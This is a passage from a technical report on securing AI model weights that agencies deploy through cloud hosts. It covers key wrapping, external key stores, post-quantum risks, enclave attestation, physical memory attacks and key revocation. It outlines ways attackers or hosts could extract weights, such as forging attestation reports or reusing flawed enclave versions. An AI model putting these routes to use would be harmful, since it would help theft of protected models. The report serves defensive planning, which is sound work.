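In late 2026, some of the cryptography used in this equipment also came into doubt. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name any algorithm. It says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

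Weight files are usually encrypted with AES-256, a symmetric cipher, which means that the same secret key encrypts and decrypts. An attacker with an encrypted file has no known method much better than trying the 2^256 possible keys. Even a large quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, would need about 2^128 steps to find the key.

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, a public one that encrypts and a private one that decrypts. It lets a customer send a wrapping key to the host's HSM without the two having shared a secret beforehand:

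1. The HSM generates a key pair and sends out the public key.
2. The customer encrypts the wrapping key with it and sends back the result.
3. The HSM decrypts the wrapping key with the private key, which never left the device.

The public key mathematically determines the private one. The method is safe only while nobody can calculate the private key from the public one in a reasonable time, so a better algorithm or a new kind of computer can break it without trying every key. TLS also uses public-key methods to set up its connections, including the one that carries plaintext data keys from the KMS to a server.

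Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to NSA (2026). An adversary that recorded the import of a wrapping key could later break the public-key step and recover the key. If it had also copied the encrypted weight files and their wrapped data keys, it could then unwrap the data keys and decrypt the weights without attacking AES-256. Replacing the wrapping key in the meantime wouldn't help, because the old key would still unwrap the data keys in the stolen copies. If the adversary had not yet taken the files, the developer could protect them by creating new data keys and re-encrypting the whole terabyte. Generating the wrapping key in the host's HSM avoids the import step, but the customer then has no copy of the key.

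The official advice concentrates on these public-key methods. On December 2, NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography and to list the public-key algorithms and digital signatures they depend on. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's plan for the change, deals with replacing signatures and key establishment, the step by which two machines agree on a secret key.

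Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on round-reduced AES, a version with fewer of the repeated scrambling steps than the real cipher. The attack affected no production system. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, observes that outsiders can't easily check this kind of speedup. Anyone can test a complete break by running it to see whether it recovers a key, but even a computer-checked proof of a speedup depends on experts having stated the theorem correctly.

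HSMs also rely on digital signatures to check that their firmware, the software built into the device, is genuine. An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature might be able to install firmware that releases keys. The NSA warns that signature checks of this kind may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some equipment will need replacing.

Few validated hardware security modules (HSMs) support post-quantum algorithms. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) searched 854 FIPS 140-3 records and found 23 that covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum standards for key establishment and signatures. Only six were HSMs. Yet new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Amazon,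 Google, Microsoft and Oracle endorsed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Even the new standards may not last as long as an HSM. Otto notes that Anthropic published separate research in the same week that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic found no practical break but said it was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. A buyer choosing an HSM now therefore has reason to ask whether it can accept different algorithms later. NSA advises leaving enough memory and processing power for that.

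## External key stores and hold-your-own-key

A customer that doesn't want its wrapping key in the host's data center, even inside an HSM, can keep it in its own equipment elsewhere. This is usually called hold your own key, but the phrase covers two different designs.

### Two designs with one name

In one design, the customer runs an external key store, a key system outside the host's cloud that the host's KMS must call each time it wraps or unwraps a data key. The host never has the wrapping key, but it receives the data keys and decrypts the files itself. AWS's *External key stores* and Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* use the phrase in this sense.

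Hold-your-own-key can also mean that the customer encrypts files before uploading them and never gives the host the keys. A developer could store a spare copy of its weights this way for years, and neither the host nor an intruder in the host's data center could read it.

Running the spare copy is harder. The developer can download the files and run the model on its own machines, but then the host no longer runs it. If the developer instead sends the data keys to a server in the host's cloud, the server decrypts the weights into memory that the host may be able to read. Encrypting the weights before upload therefore cannot by itself protect them from a host that has to run them, but the developer can also use hardware that shields the server's memory.

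In 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, made the same distinction in draft advice on sending personal data abroad. For backups and similar storage, the Board accepted encryption as effective if the sender, or an approved party acting for it, kept sole control of the keys, according to a passage quoted in *Feedback to the EDPB regarding Recommendations 01/2020* (2020). The Board found no adequate safeguard when a cloud company needs readable data to do its work, as Mondaq's *EDPB Releases Recommendations for Supplementary Measures for Transfers of Personal Data* reports.

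### One request through AWS External Key Store

A customer of AWS External Key Store supplies an external key manager, which stores and uses the key, and a proxy, which passes requests between the manager and AWS's KMS. The manager can be an HSM or ordinary software and can run on the customer's premises, in a rented data center or in another company's cloud.

Suppose a developer keeps its 256 weight files in S3 and protects their data keys with a key in an external store. Loading one file then takes six steps:

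1. A server asks S3 for the file, and S3 sends the file's wrapped data key to the KMS.
2. The KMS checks the key's policy. If the policy allows the request, the KMS forwards the wrapped data key to the proxy, signing the message with a credential that the proxy's owner issued.
3. The proxy checks the signature, applies any rules of its own about who may use the key, and passes the wrapped data key to the external key manager.
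4. The key manager removes one layer of encryption and returns the result through the proxy.
5. The KMS removes a second layer with a key of its own and gives S3 the plaintext data key.
6. S3 decrypts the file and sends it to the server over TLS.

AWS calls the two layers double encryption. When the KMS first generates a data key d, it encrypts d with key material a, which never leaves AWS's HSMs in plaintext. The external key manager then encrypts the result with the external key x:

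E = Encrypt(x, Encrypt(a, d))

The proxy and the key manager therefore handle the data key only in encrypted form. An adversary who recorded the traffic between AWS and the proxy, and years later broke the public-key cryptography protecting it, would still have to break AWS's symmetric encryption to read the data key.

| Component | What it handles | What it never receives |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | Encrypted file, wrapped data key, plaintext data key, readable weights | Either wrapping key |
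| AWS's KMS | Wrapped data key, plaintext data key, caller's identity | External key, weights |
| Proxy | Encrypted data key, caller's identity | Plaintext data key, weights |
| External key manager | External key, encrypted data key | Plaintext data key, weights |

Neither AWS nor the holder of the external key can recover the data key alone. AWS says that a customer who has the external key still can't decrypt the files outside AWS, so a party that holds only that key can't run the model elsewhere. The customer also can't recreate a deleted KMS key, because the ciphertext contains metadata unique to the old one.

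S3 receives the plaintext data key, as it would with an ordinary customer-managed key, and some AWS services keep data keys in memory for a while. The external store's operator can approve or refuse each unwrap request, but the store does not hide the weights from the host.

That decision also depends on information from AWS. Under AWS's specification for the proxy, each decryption request includes the login that made it, the KMS key and the operation, and may include the AWS service and network involved. AWS's sample request also has labels for a project and a department. The signature proves that the request came from AWS's KMS, but the proxy can't check which login started it. A developer could set the proxy to refuse every login except those of the inference servers, which would stop an intruder using a different login but wouldn't stop AWS from misreporting the login.

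### Speed limits and a large restart

The proxy must answer each request within 250 milliseconds or the request fails. AWS's *Create an external key store* also recommends placing the key manager close enough to the AWS region for a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the key manager can be at most 3,500 kilometers away. San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, is roughly 3,900 kilometers from AWS's data centers in northern Virginia. A key manager in San Francisco could probably meet the 250-millisecond limit but not the recommendation.

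AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default limit of 1,800 requests per second for each external key store. Keys in AWS's standard store get between 10,000 and 100,000, depending on the region. AWS's documents conflict on whether the lower limit can be raised. The quota table marks it as not adjustable, while the proxy specification says AWS will consider an increase for customers who can show that their equipment can handle it.

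Now suppose that a power failure ends and 500 servers restart together, each loading 256 files with separate data keys:

500 × 256 = 128,000 requests

128,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 71 seconds

With a key in the standard store, the same requests would take about 13 seconds at 10,000 a second and just over one second at 100,000.

A delay of 71 seconds is tolerable, since a server with a 100-gigabit network connection needs at least 80 seconds to download a terabyte of weights anyway. But 71 seconds is the best case, because the KMS rejects requests above the limit, so the servers must retry, and poorly timed retries waste capacity. If the loading software fetches each file in eight pieces and makes a KMS request for each piece, the total rises to 1,024,000 requests, which take about nine and a half minutes.

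The developer could split the files among several external stores, since AWS allows up to ten custom key stores per account in each region and counts each store's requests separately. The proxies and key managers behind those stores would need to handle the extra load, and all the requests would still count toward the account's ordinary limit.

Another way is to encrypt all 256 files with one data key and have each server unwrap it once and decrypt the files itself. The restart then takes 500 requests, or less than a third of a second. A leak of that key would expose the whole model, but the added risk is fairly small because, if each file had its own key, a server allowed to unwrap one could usually unwrap the other 255 too.

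AWS says external key stores suit only low request rates and must not be used for high-volume work with S3. A model deployment fits this limit poorly because it may send almost no requests for weeks and then send them all at once, when the agency most wants the model back.

### Google's and Microsoft's versions

Google's equivalent, Cloud External Key Manager, also encrypts twice, once with key material inside Google's KMS and once with the customer's external key. Decryption needs both. Google Cloud lists its Agent Platform among the services that accept these keys, so a developer could use one to protect a model it uploads there.

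Google can reach the key manager over the internet or through a private network. With a private connection and a compatible key manager, the customer can let Google's KMS send requests to create, rotate and destroy external keys. This saves work, and the customer can withdraw the permission. But data becomes unreadable as soon as Google's KMS destroys its half of a key, even if the external half still exists.

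Google's version also offers Key Access Justifications, a feature that sends the key manager a reason code with each request to use the key. The customer's policy allows or refuses the request based on that code. Most requests come from automated systems doing the customer's own work. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* also lists reasons a Google employee might start one, such as making backups, answering a support request, investigating abuse or checking whether an outage has affected the customer.

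A developer could allow requests that load its model for customers and refuse those that let a Google engineer decrypt it for debugging. Refusing may leave Google unable to provide support it has agreed to provide. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* lists two key-management vendors, Fortanix and Thales, whose products can enforce this policy outside Google. Without one of these products, Google's own KMS enforces it.

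The feature is available only with Assured Workloads, Google's sets of controls for regulated customers. It applies when a server decrypts the stored weights, but not afterward. Google also supplies the codes, and the key manager cannot independently confirm them. AWS's requests include the caller's identity and Google's include a reason, but in both cases the customer judges the host's request using information from the host.

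Microsoft announced a public preview of external key management for Azure Managed HSM on July 7, 2026. Applications still send their requests to Managed HSM. When a request needs the external key, Managed HSM forwards it to the customer's hardware and returns the result. Customers have to ask their Microsoft account team to turn on the feature. Microsoft published the interface as an open specification and leaves customers and vendors to provide the proxy. One vendor, Securosys, gives a 250-millisecond limit for its Azure proxy, the same limit AWS sets for its own.

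| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Available | Available | Public preview, on request |
| Regions | All with AWS's KMS, except two in China | Most single regions | All "Azure public regions" |
| Time allowed for an answer | 250 milliseconds | Not specified | 250 milliseconds |
| What the request tells the key manager's operator | Who is asking, and for which operation | The reason, for some regulated customers | Not specified |

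### Whether the extra control is worth the trouble

AWS advises most customers against using its external key stores because, it says, the added work and greater risk of delays and failures will outweigh the perceived security benefit. In recent guidance, it states more bluntly that external key stores "are not recommended" unless a customer has a fixed requirement to keep keys outside AWS. AWS reported that, when the feature launched, one of its product managers compared using it to "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path." If the customer's equipment fails or responds too slowly, every AWS service that depends on the key also fails.

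AWS suggests importing a key that expires after a very short time, which might give similar control without depending on outside equipment. Microsoft likewise says that external key management, which it offers in preview, exists to meet specific regulations and does not improve on the basic security of Managed HSM.

Baxter (2026) wrote *Taking Control of Cloud Encryption* for Entrust, a security company that supports the Azure feature. Baxter describes keeping keys under one's own control, apart from the data they protect, as a long-standing best practice that improves sovereignty, governance and resilience. Microsoft's *External key management* also says that externally held keys can meet sovereignty requirements in regulated sectors. The resilience claim is hard to reconcile with AWS's warning. An external store keeps the key away from a failure or break-in at the host, but it also adds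 equipment that has to work before anyone can read the data.

The better argument for an outside store is that a customer may not fully trust its host. A host with an imported key could use it without telling the customer, perhaps because a foreign court had ordered it to. With an outside store, the host must request the customer's authorization each time it needs to unwrap a data key. The customer can refuse, and it has a log of the requests that the host can't edit. AWS lists independent authorization and a separate audit trail among the reasons to choose an external store. A short-lived imported key provides neither while AWS has it.

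This argument is weaker for model weights than for stored records, because a host that runs the model could keep the plaintext data keys from one approved load. An outside store is still useful to an agency or developer that mainly wants a say in each future load.

Vendors on both sides have products to sell. AWS and Microsoft sell the key services they recommend instead, and Entrust sells equipment for keeping keys elsewhere. But AWS charges the same for a KMS key in either kind of store, so its advice doesn't obviously bring in more money per key.

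### Who runs the outside store

A request to an external key store on AWS must satisfy both the KMS key's policy, which the owner of the AWS account controls, and any rules the store's proxy has. Different organizations can control the policy and the proxy's rules. For example, the proxy's network connection can belong to a different AWS account from the store's.

If the developer runs the key store and owns the account, it can refuse any future load without the host's help. Turning off the proxy blocks new requests, which AWS calls a kill switch. The developer also learns about the agency's deployment, because each request shows when a server loaded a file and which login it used. For example, a developer whose model has 256 files could work out from 128,000 requests in two minutes that about 500 servers had started. An agency might reasonably consider the size and timing of its deployment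 sensitive.

If the agency runs the store instead, those records stay with the agency. It can stop the host from loading the model and can see every attempt. If the KMS key is in the developer's account, the developer can also block loading by changing the key's policy or deleting the key. But the developer couldn't bypass the agency by connecting the KMS key to a different store, because only the agency's external key removes the outer layer from the existing data keys. Loading the model would therefore require both parties' permission. If the agency controlled both the store and the AWS account, it could keep loading the model after a dispute with the developer for as long as the host cooperated.

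A third company could also run the store. NSA and CISA describe using a second cloud company's KMS for this purpose, and Microsoft allows a trusted third party to operate the hardware. On AWS and Google, such a custodian can refuse an unwrap request but never receives a plaintext data key or any weights, because the data key is encrypted twice. A developer and an agency could give it a veto over decryption without trusting it with the model. They would need to agree on when it should refuse, since the custodian couldn't tell from the login or reason code in a request which of them was right about the contract.

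Google sells a version of this called partner-managed EKM, in which a partner company creates and manages the external keys for the customer. The partner also sets up the project in Google's KMS that manages Google's half of each key. A contract that relies on two separate vetoes would need to specify who administers that project afterward, or the partner might control both halves.

### Isolated and government regions

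A developer can't use a key store on the internet to control a model in an air-gapped region. AWS's KMS can reach a key store's proxy in two ways. It can send requests over the internet to a public address, which is impossible from an isolated region, or it can use a private connection whose AWS endpoint must be in the same region as the key store. The proxy behind that endpoint can be outside AWS, such as in a private data center, but it still needs a network route to the region. For a classified region, the proxy must therefore be in a data center on the classified side.

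The standard private connection also requires a verified name under a public internet domain and a certificate from an authority on AWS's approved list. An isolated region would need its own versions of both.

A developer's own key manager and proxy would have to be on the classified network too, probably in a building controlled by the agency, the host or a cleared contractor. That removes much of the benefit of an outside store, because the developer would again depend on the HSM's tamper resistance. The agency could run a store there much more easily than the developer could, because it already has cleared staff and equipment on the network.

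AWS says it offers external key stores in every region that has its KMS except Beijing and Ningxia. That includes GovCloud, where proxies can't use one of the otherwise acceptable ciphers. Because GovCloud has an internet connection, a developer could use a key store outside AWS for a model hosted there. AWS's statement doesn't name the Secret and Top Secret regions, but read literally, it would cover them if they have KMS. An agency would need to ask AWS whether the feature works in those regions and which networks it can connect to. AWS also publishes instructions for setting up external key stores in its European Sovereign Cloud.

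On Google Cloud, the set of Assured Workloads controls an agency chooses determines which types of key it can use and whether it can refuse requests based on their reason codes. Microsoft's preview announcement covers Azure's public regions and does not mention Azure Government, its separate cloud for US agencies.

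## Releasing the key only to verified hardware

None of the arrangements described so far protects the weights once the server has decrypted them into ordinary memory. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting them inside an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), which the machine's operator should not be able to read. The key service releases the data key only to approved software running in the enclave.

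### How the key reaches the enclave

An enclave can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that cloud customers usually rent. In Intel's version for virtual machines, according to Asad and Grunseid, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never have. The processor also detects attempts to alter that memory.

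Attestation gives a remote developer evidence that a server is running this way, which a network connection alone can't show. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software inside, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. It then signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a private key whose certificate traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

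Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out how a KMS can use this report to decide whether to release a key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a vendor design for the same purpose, adds a check that the report is fresh. Together they give the following process:

1. The host copies the encrypted weight files and their wrapped data keys to the server and starts the enclave. The enclave contains software for loading and running a model, but no secrets.
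2. A verifier sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The enclave generates a new key pair. The hardware signs a report that contains the software's fingerprint, the nonce and the public key.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved values, and confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent.
5. If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the enclave's public key.
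6. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The host's own software carries the encrypted data key to the enclave but can't read it, because the private key never leaves the enclave.

If the host added a line of code to copy the weights, the fingerprint would change and verification would fail. If the host ran the approved software in ordinary memory, the hardware wouldn't sign a report. An old report from a genuine enclave would also fail because it would contain the wrong nonce. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* extends the check to the machine's firmware, the virtual machine's launch settings and the state of the accelerators.

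The accelerators matter because they hold most of the weights and are separate chips from the main processor. If the accelerators support confidential computing, software in the processor's enclave can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for transfer to the accelerators, which decrypt them in their own protected memory. Asad and Grunseid's test machine also encrypted traffic between accelerators. For older accelerators, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which the processor lets only the enclave communicate with them. The weights then travel unencrypted between the chips, and the two companies warn that this approach is "not airtight."

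### A design for parties that don't trust each other

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's machines, network and storage. Each of the three parties also treats the other two as possible attackers. The developer's weights and the agency's questions must be readable inside the enclave, so all three parties need to trust the program running there.

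It therefore matters who builds that program. If the developer builds it, the agency can't be sure that it doesn't pass on questions and answers, and if the host builds it, the developer can't be sure that it doesn't leak the weights. Publishing the source code helps, but the finished program might not match the source. The paper's main remedy is a reproducible build, a process that turns the same source into exactly the same file every time. Each party can then compile the program itself, compare the result with the published version, and know which fingerprint to expect.

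The KMS can be in one of three places, and the choice largely determines who could still get at the weights.

| Where the KMS runs | Main advantage | Main difficulty | Who could still decrypt the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's account in the host's cloud | Built-in support for checking enclaves | The host has physical and network access to the KMS | The developer, the host, or an intruder who takes over either |
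| The developer's own machine elsewhere | The host can't edit the release policy | The developer must build a secure KMS and check reports correctly | The developer |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key | Only the enclave's software |

The first option, keeping the key in the host's KMS, is the most convenient, but it weakens the reason for using confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a host running the KMS could bypass the security policy and decrypt the weights. They give the same warning about any KMS that another party controls and protects only with software rules. An enclave in a government cloud therefore doesn't fully exclude the host if the host's KMS holds the key.

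The developer also has to remove the fingerprints of flawed versions of the enclave program from the KMS policy. Suppose someone discovers a flaw in version 1 and the developer releases version 2. If the KMS still accepts version 1, an attacker can start the old program, pass attestation, and use the flaw to take the weights. For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests connecting the KMS only when a server needs to decrypt the weights, which would suit a deployment that loads its model only a few times a year.

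### What RAND and the 2026 agenda recommend

RAND's study of how to protect weights defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, cover theft attempts by groups ranging from leading cyber institutions to the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels when the technology is available, on three conditions. The enclave must resist physical attack, its code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the hardware must generate and store the encryption key inside the enclave.

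The last condition would change who holds the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read it as effectively requiring a KMS inside the enclave, so no company, including the developer, would possess the key. The developer would normally still have a readable copy of the weights from training. To avoid that, it would have to destroy the copy or train the model in an enclave, both of which the paper mentions.

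Confidential computing also came fourth for importance in the 2026 ranking by Gekker and colleagues. They began with five interviews and a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas at a workshop and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing work on it.

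Confidential computing averaged 42.73, not far behind the top project, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, which scored 46.89. The experts also disagreed less about confidential computing than about any of the other 19 projects in the paper's detailed table. Yet it had the lowest cost-effectiveness in that table, at 0.02. The researchers used this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

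A project scores badly if it is difficult or if many others are already working on it. The low figure is therefore a reason not to start another project in a busy field, but only weak evidence about whether a developer should use the technology. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to live services on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS, but don't say whether either effort includes classified regions.

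The sample was small and came mostly from professional networks. Several of the researchers also work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs. They disclosed that Irregular sells security testing that some of the agenda's recommendations would promote, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

### The cost in speed

A developer is unlikely to use an enclave that halves the speed of its model. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on speed by running the same work on their B200 server with the protection on and then off. The server's main processors used Intel's enclave technology.

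| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One accelerator, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-weight model on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| Standard or poorly suited configurations | 30–40% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

The calculations ran at almost full speed. Most of the slowdown came from communication, because each piece of work that the processor sent to an accelerator took about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. In one test, the processor sent about 181 pieces of work for each step of text generation, and the protection lengthened a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single unit, the protection lengthened it only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

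Using more accelerators increases the loss because they have to encrypt what they send each other. Four accelerators produced 94 percent as much output as eight, so an agency with a model that fits on four may have little reason to spread it over eight.

Loading is slower too, but probably not by enough to matter. Data moved to each accelerator at about 10 gigabytes per second. If all eight could load at that rate in parallel, a terabyte of weights would take 12.5 seconds:

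1,000 ÷ (8 × 10) = 12.5 seconds

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the time for attestation or for starting the enclave, and they assumed the enclave was secure. Their employer sells confidential computing, but they describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The results suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to leave frontier weights unprotected during inference, if the host's engineers configure the software properly.

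### Gemini on a customer's premises

Google sells a version of this protection to customers that want Gemini in their own buildings, through a product called Google Distributed Cloud that comes in two forms. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the air-gapped form as fully disconnected and running on hardware that Google supplies. The connected form runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software.

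The air-gapped form of Google Distributed Cloud is authorized for US Secret and Top Secret work, according to *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Gemini became generally available on it in August 2025. Gemini entered preview on the connected form at the same time.

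In the connected form, as Google Cloud describes it, the customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, in a configuration Google has certified, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, and Google keeps checking them through a regular signal over the internet. If that signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. An agency using this form would have the weights in its own building but would still depend on Google, and on its internet connection, to keep the model running.

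A disconnected machine can't send that signal. Google doesn't appear to have explained publicly how the keys reach such a machine or who controls them afterward. Even for the connected form, Google Cloud describes attestation but doesn't say who holds the keys to the weights.

The most detailed public description of a disconnected Gemini machine comes from Cirrascale, a cloud company that partners with Google. In April 2026 it announced a preview of Gemini on a Google-certified Dell server with eight Nvidia accelerators. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the model exists only in volatile memory, so it is erased when the power goes off.

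That leaves open how the machine recovers from a power cut. If it keeps no copy of the weights on disk, somebody has to reconnect it to Google or bring a replacement, the two ways Driggers gave for installing a new version of Gemini. If it keeps an encrypted copy on disk and loses only the readable one, it needs a key from somewhere on the site. Driggers's description fits the first explanation better, but a classified facility might not keep tolerating the loss of its model at every power failure.

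It is also unclear which of Google's two forms Cirrascale is selling. Cirrascale or the customer owns the server, as in the connected form, and the hardware is similar to that form's. But Driggers described a machine cut off from the internet and Google's cloud, while Google says the connected form needs constant internet access.

NVIDIA's general design for closed models on customers' premises is one way to get the keys to a disconnected site. The developer writes the rules for releasing the model's keys, then loads both into a KMS on the customer's premises. After that, attestation can happen entirely inside the building. NVIDIA says that the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights" under this arrangement. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists a project in which Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use the same hardware to protect closed weights on customers' own sites.

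### Attackers who can touch the machine

Confidential computing works best against an attacker who controls the host's software remotely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks their design inherits from its hardware.

In October 2025, academic researchers published three such attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three required physical access to the server and fairly cheap equipment connected to its memory. Together they affected enclaves on Intel and AMD processors, and TEE.fail worked on machines with DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

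Besides data from protected memory, the researchers recovered private keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with one of those keys could sign a report for a machine that has no protection. The signature would be valid and the fingerprint would be an approved one, so a remote KMS would send the data key. TEE.fail showed that the same weakness undermines attestation for Nvidia's accelerators, because that attestation relies partly on the processor beside them.

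The attacks matter less in a commercial data center, where guards and cameras limit who can work on a server unobserved. But the host employs those guards, and the developer wants to exclude the host too. The problem is worse on an agency's premises, because the agency has the machine for years and can keep everyone else away from it. Given the vendors' reply, RAND's condition about physical attacks is also hard to meet with ordinary server hardware.

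Driggers said that Cirrascale's machine responds to tampering by turning itself off and recording the violation, and that it then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. He didn't explain what triggers the shutdown, so it is hard to judge whether the machine would detect equipment like the researchers'.

A more ambitious option is a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them, much as an HSM does with keys. Gekker and colleagues ranked it eighth for importance. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request. Current enclaves depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights, so a single simple device would give attackers less to exploit. Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years away. Even with one in place, someone could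 ask the model many questions and train an imitation on the answers.

### Who controls the check

With attestation, the party that writes the release policy decides which software may read the weights. A developer could approve only a program it has audited, and the host could then run that program but not change it. If the agency wrote the policy instead, it could approve its own program that saved the weights to disk, and the hardware would correctly report that the approved program was running.

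The location of the KMS determines how long the developer keeps this power. If the KMS is on the developer's own network, the developer can change the rules before each load. In NVIDIA's on-premises design, it can change them only if it can reach the KMS, which at an air-gapped site probably means sending a cleared employee. NVIDIA's list of components provides for approved values that expire, so a developer could require the site to request new ones every few months.

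Someone also has to decide which fingerprints are genuine. A second version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, for server clusters, has the confidential computing software's supplier and the platform operator register the approved values. The developer is trying to keep the operator out, so a careful developer would want to check every value itself. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* gives a "key-release authority" partial responsibility for the verifier and the policy but leaves the choice of company to the contract.

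The party that runs the verifier can approve a machine that should fail or reject one that should pass. Some hosts now let customers use a verifier that the host doesn't run. Google Cloud customers can use Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, with one of Google's confidential computing products. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) presents this as separating verification from the cloud company. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* describes a service that NVIDIA runs, a verifier on the machine itself for air-gapped sites, and a verifier that the customer hosts. NVIDIA plans to require an account for production use of its service, so a developer that relied on it would need to maintain a good relationship with NVIDIA.

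A site that runs the verifier locally still depends on the chip maker. In *Reference Implementations*, NVIDIA tells air-gapped sites to store the reference data for their accelerators in advance. That data comes from NVIDIA, and a site that rarely updates it could keep accepting firmware with a known flaw. Cohere, another model developer, puts a verifier in the customer's environment so the customer can check a deployment before using it. For some deployments, that verifier still relies on NVIDIA's service to verify the accelerator.

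The chip maker is therefore a fourth party that the other three have to trust. Its certificates make an attestation report believable, and anyone who obtained its signing keys could make an unprotected machine look genuine. Google's connected product requires the customer to subscribe to an Intel certification service. On AWS's Nitro system, the host designed the hardware itself, so the developer is relying on the host's word that the host can't read the weights, though an outside security company, NCC Group, has reviewed AWS's claims about Nitro.

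In a dispute, the developer and the agency may still find it easier to trust a chip maker than each other, since Intel and NVIDIA have no obvious stake in whether a particular agency keeps using a particular model. But chip makers answer to governments, and neither the developer nor the agency can tell by inspecting a chip whether its maker has kept the signing keys secret.

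## What withdrawing a key does to a deployed model

In each of these arrangements, some party can refuse the next request to unwrap a data key. Refusal stops a server from loading the model, but it has much less effect on a server that has already loaded it. A developer could cut off a key within a minute, and the model could still be answering questions a week later.

### Four ways to revoke a key

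An administrator can disable a key, which keeps it in the KMS but stops anyone from using it. Whoever manages access to the key can instead leave it enabled and remove one caller's permission by editing the key's policy or revoking a grant. A customer with an external key store can disconnect the store, and an administrator with the right permission can destroy the key.

| | Who can do it | When new unwrap requests start to fail | How to undo it |
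|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the key | The key's administrators | AWS: almost at once. Google: usually within a minute | Enable it again |
| Remove a permission or grant | Whoever may edit the policy or revoke grants | Usually within seconds | Restore the permission |
| Disconnect an external store | The customer that owns the store | AWS: about five minutes | Reconnect the store |
| Destroy the key | Anyone with permission to delete it | AWS: almost at once | Cancel during the waiting period; impossible afterward |

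Removing a permission is the most precise method, because it can cut off one agency's servers while other users of the same key keep their access. It can also be the fastest. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, a disabled key typically keeps working for up to a minute and in exceptional cases for several hours, while a change to permissions takes effect within seconds. Google suggests removing the permission when that delay matters. On AWS, revoking a grant usually takes a few seconds but can take several minutes, according to AWS's *Retiring and revoking grants*.

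A login in one AWS account can revoke a grant on another account's key if it has permission, but AWS says it can't schedule the key's deletion. An outside custodian with its own AWS account could therefore cut off servers that rely on a grant, but would need a login in the key owner's account to destroy the key.

AWS's *Disconnect an external key store* explains that disconnecting a store makes every key in it unavailable, whereas disabling acts on one key at a time. A developer that kept several agencies' keys in one store would cut off all of those agencies by disconnecting it.

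A party that doesn't control the key has none of these options. Customers can't disable an AWS owned key, according to AWS's *Enable and disable keys*. If AWS encrypts Bedrock's base weights with such a key, neither the developer nor the agency can revoke it.

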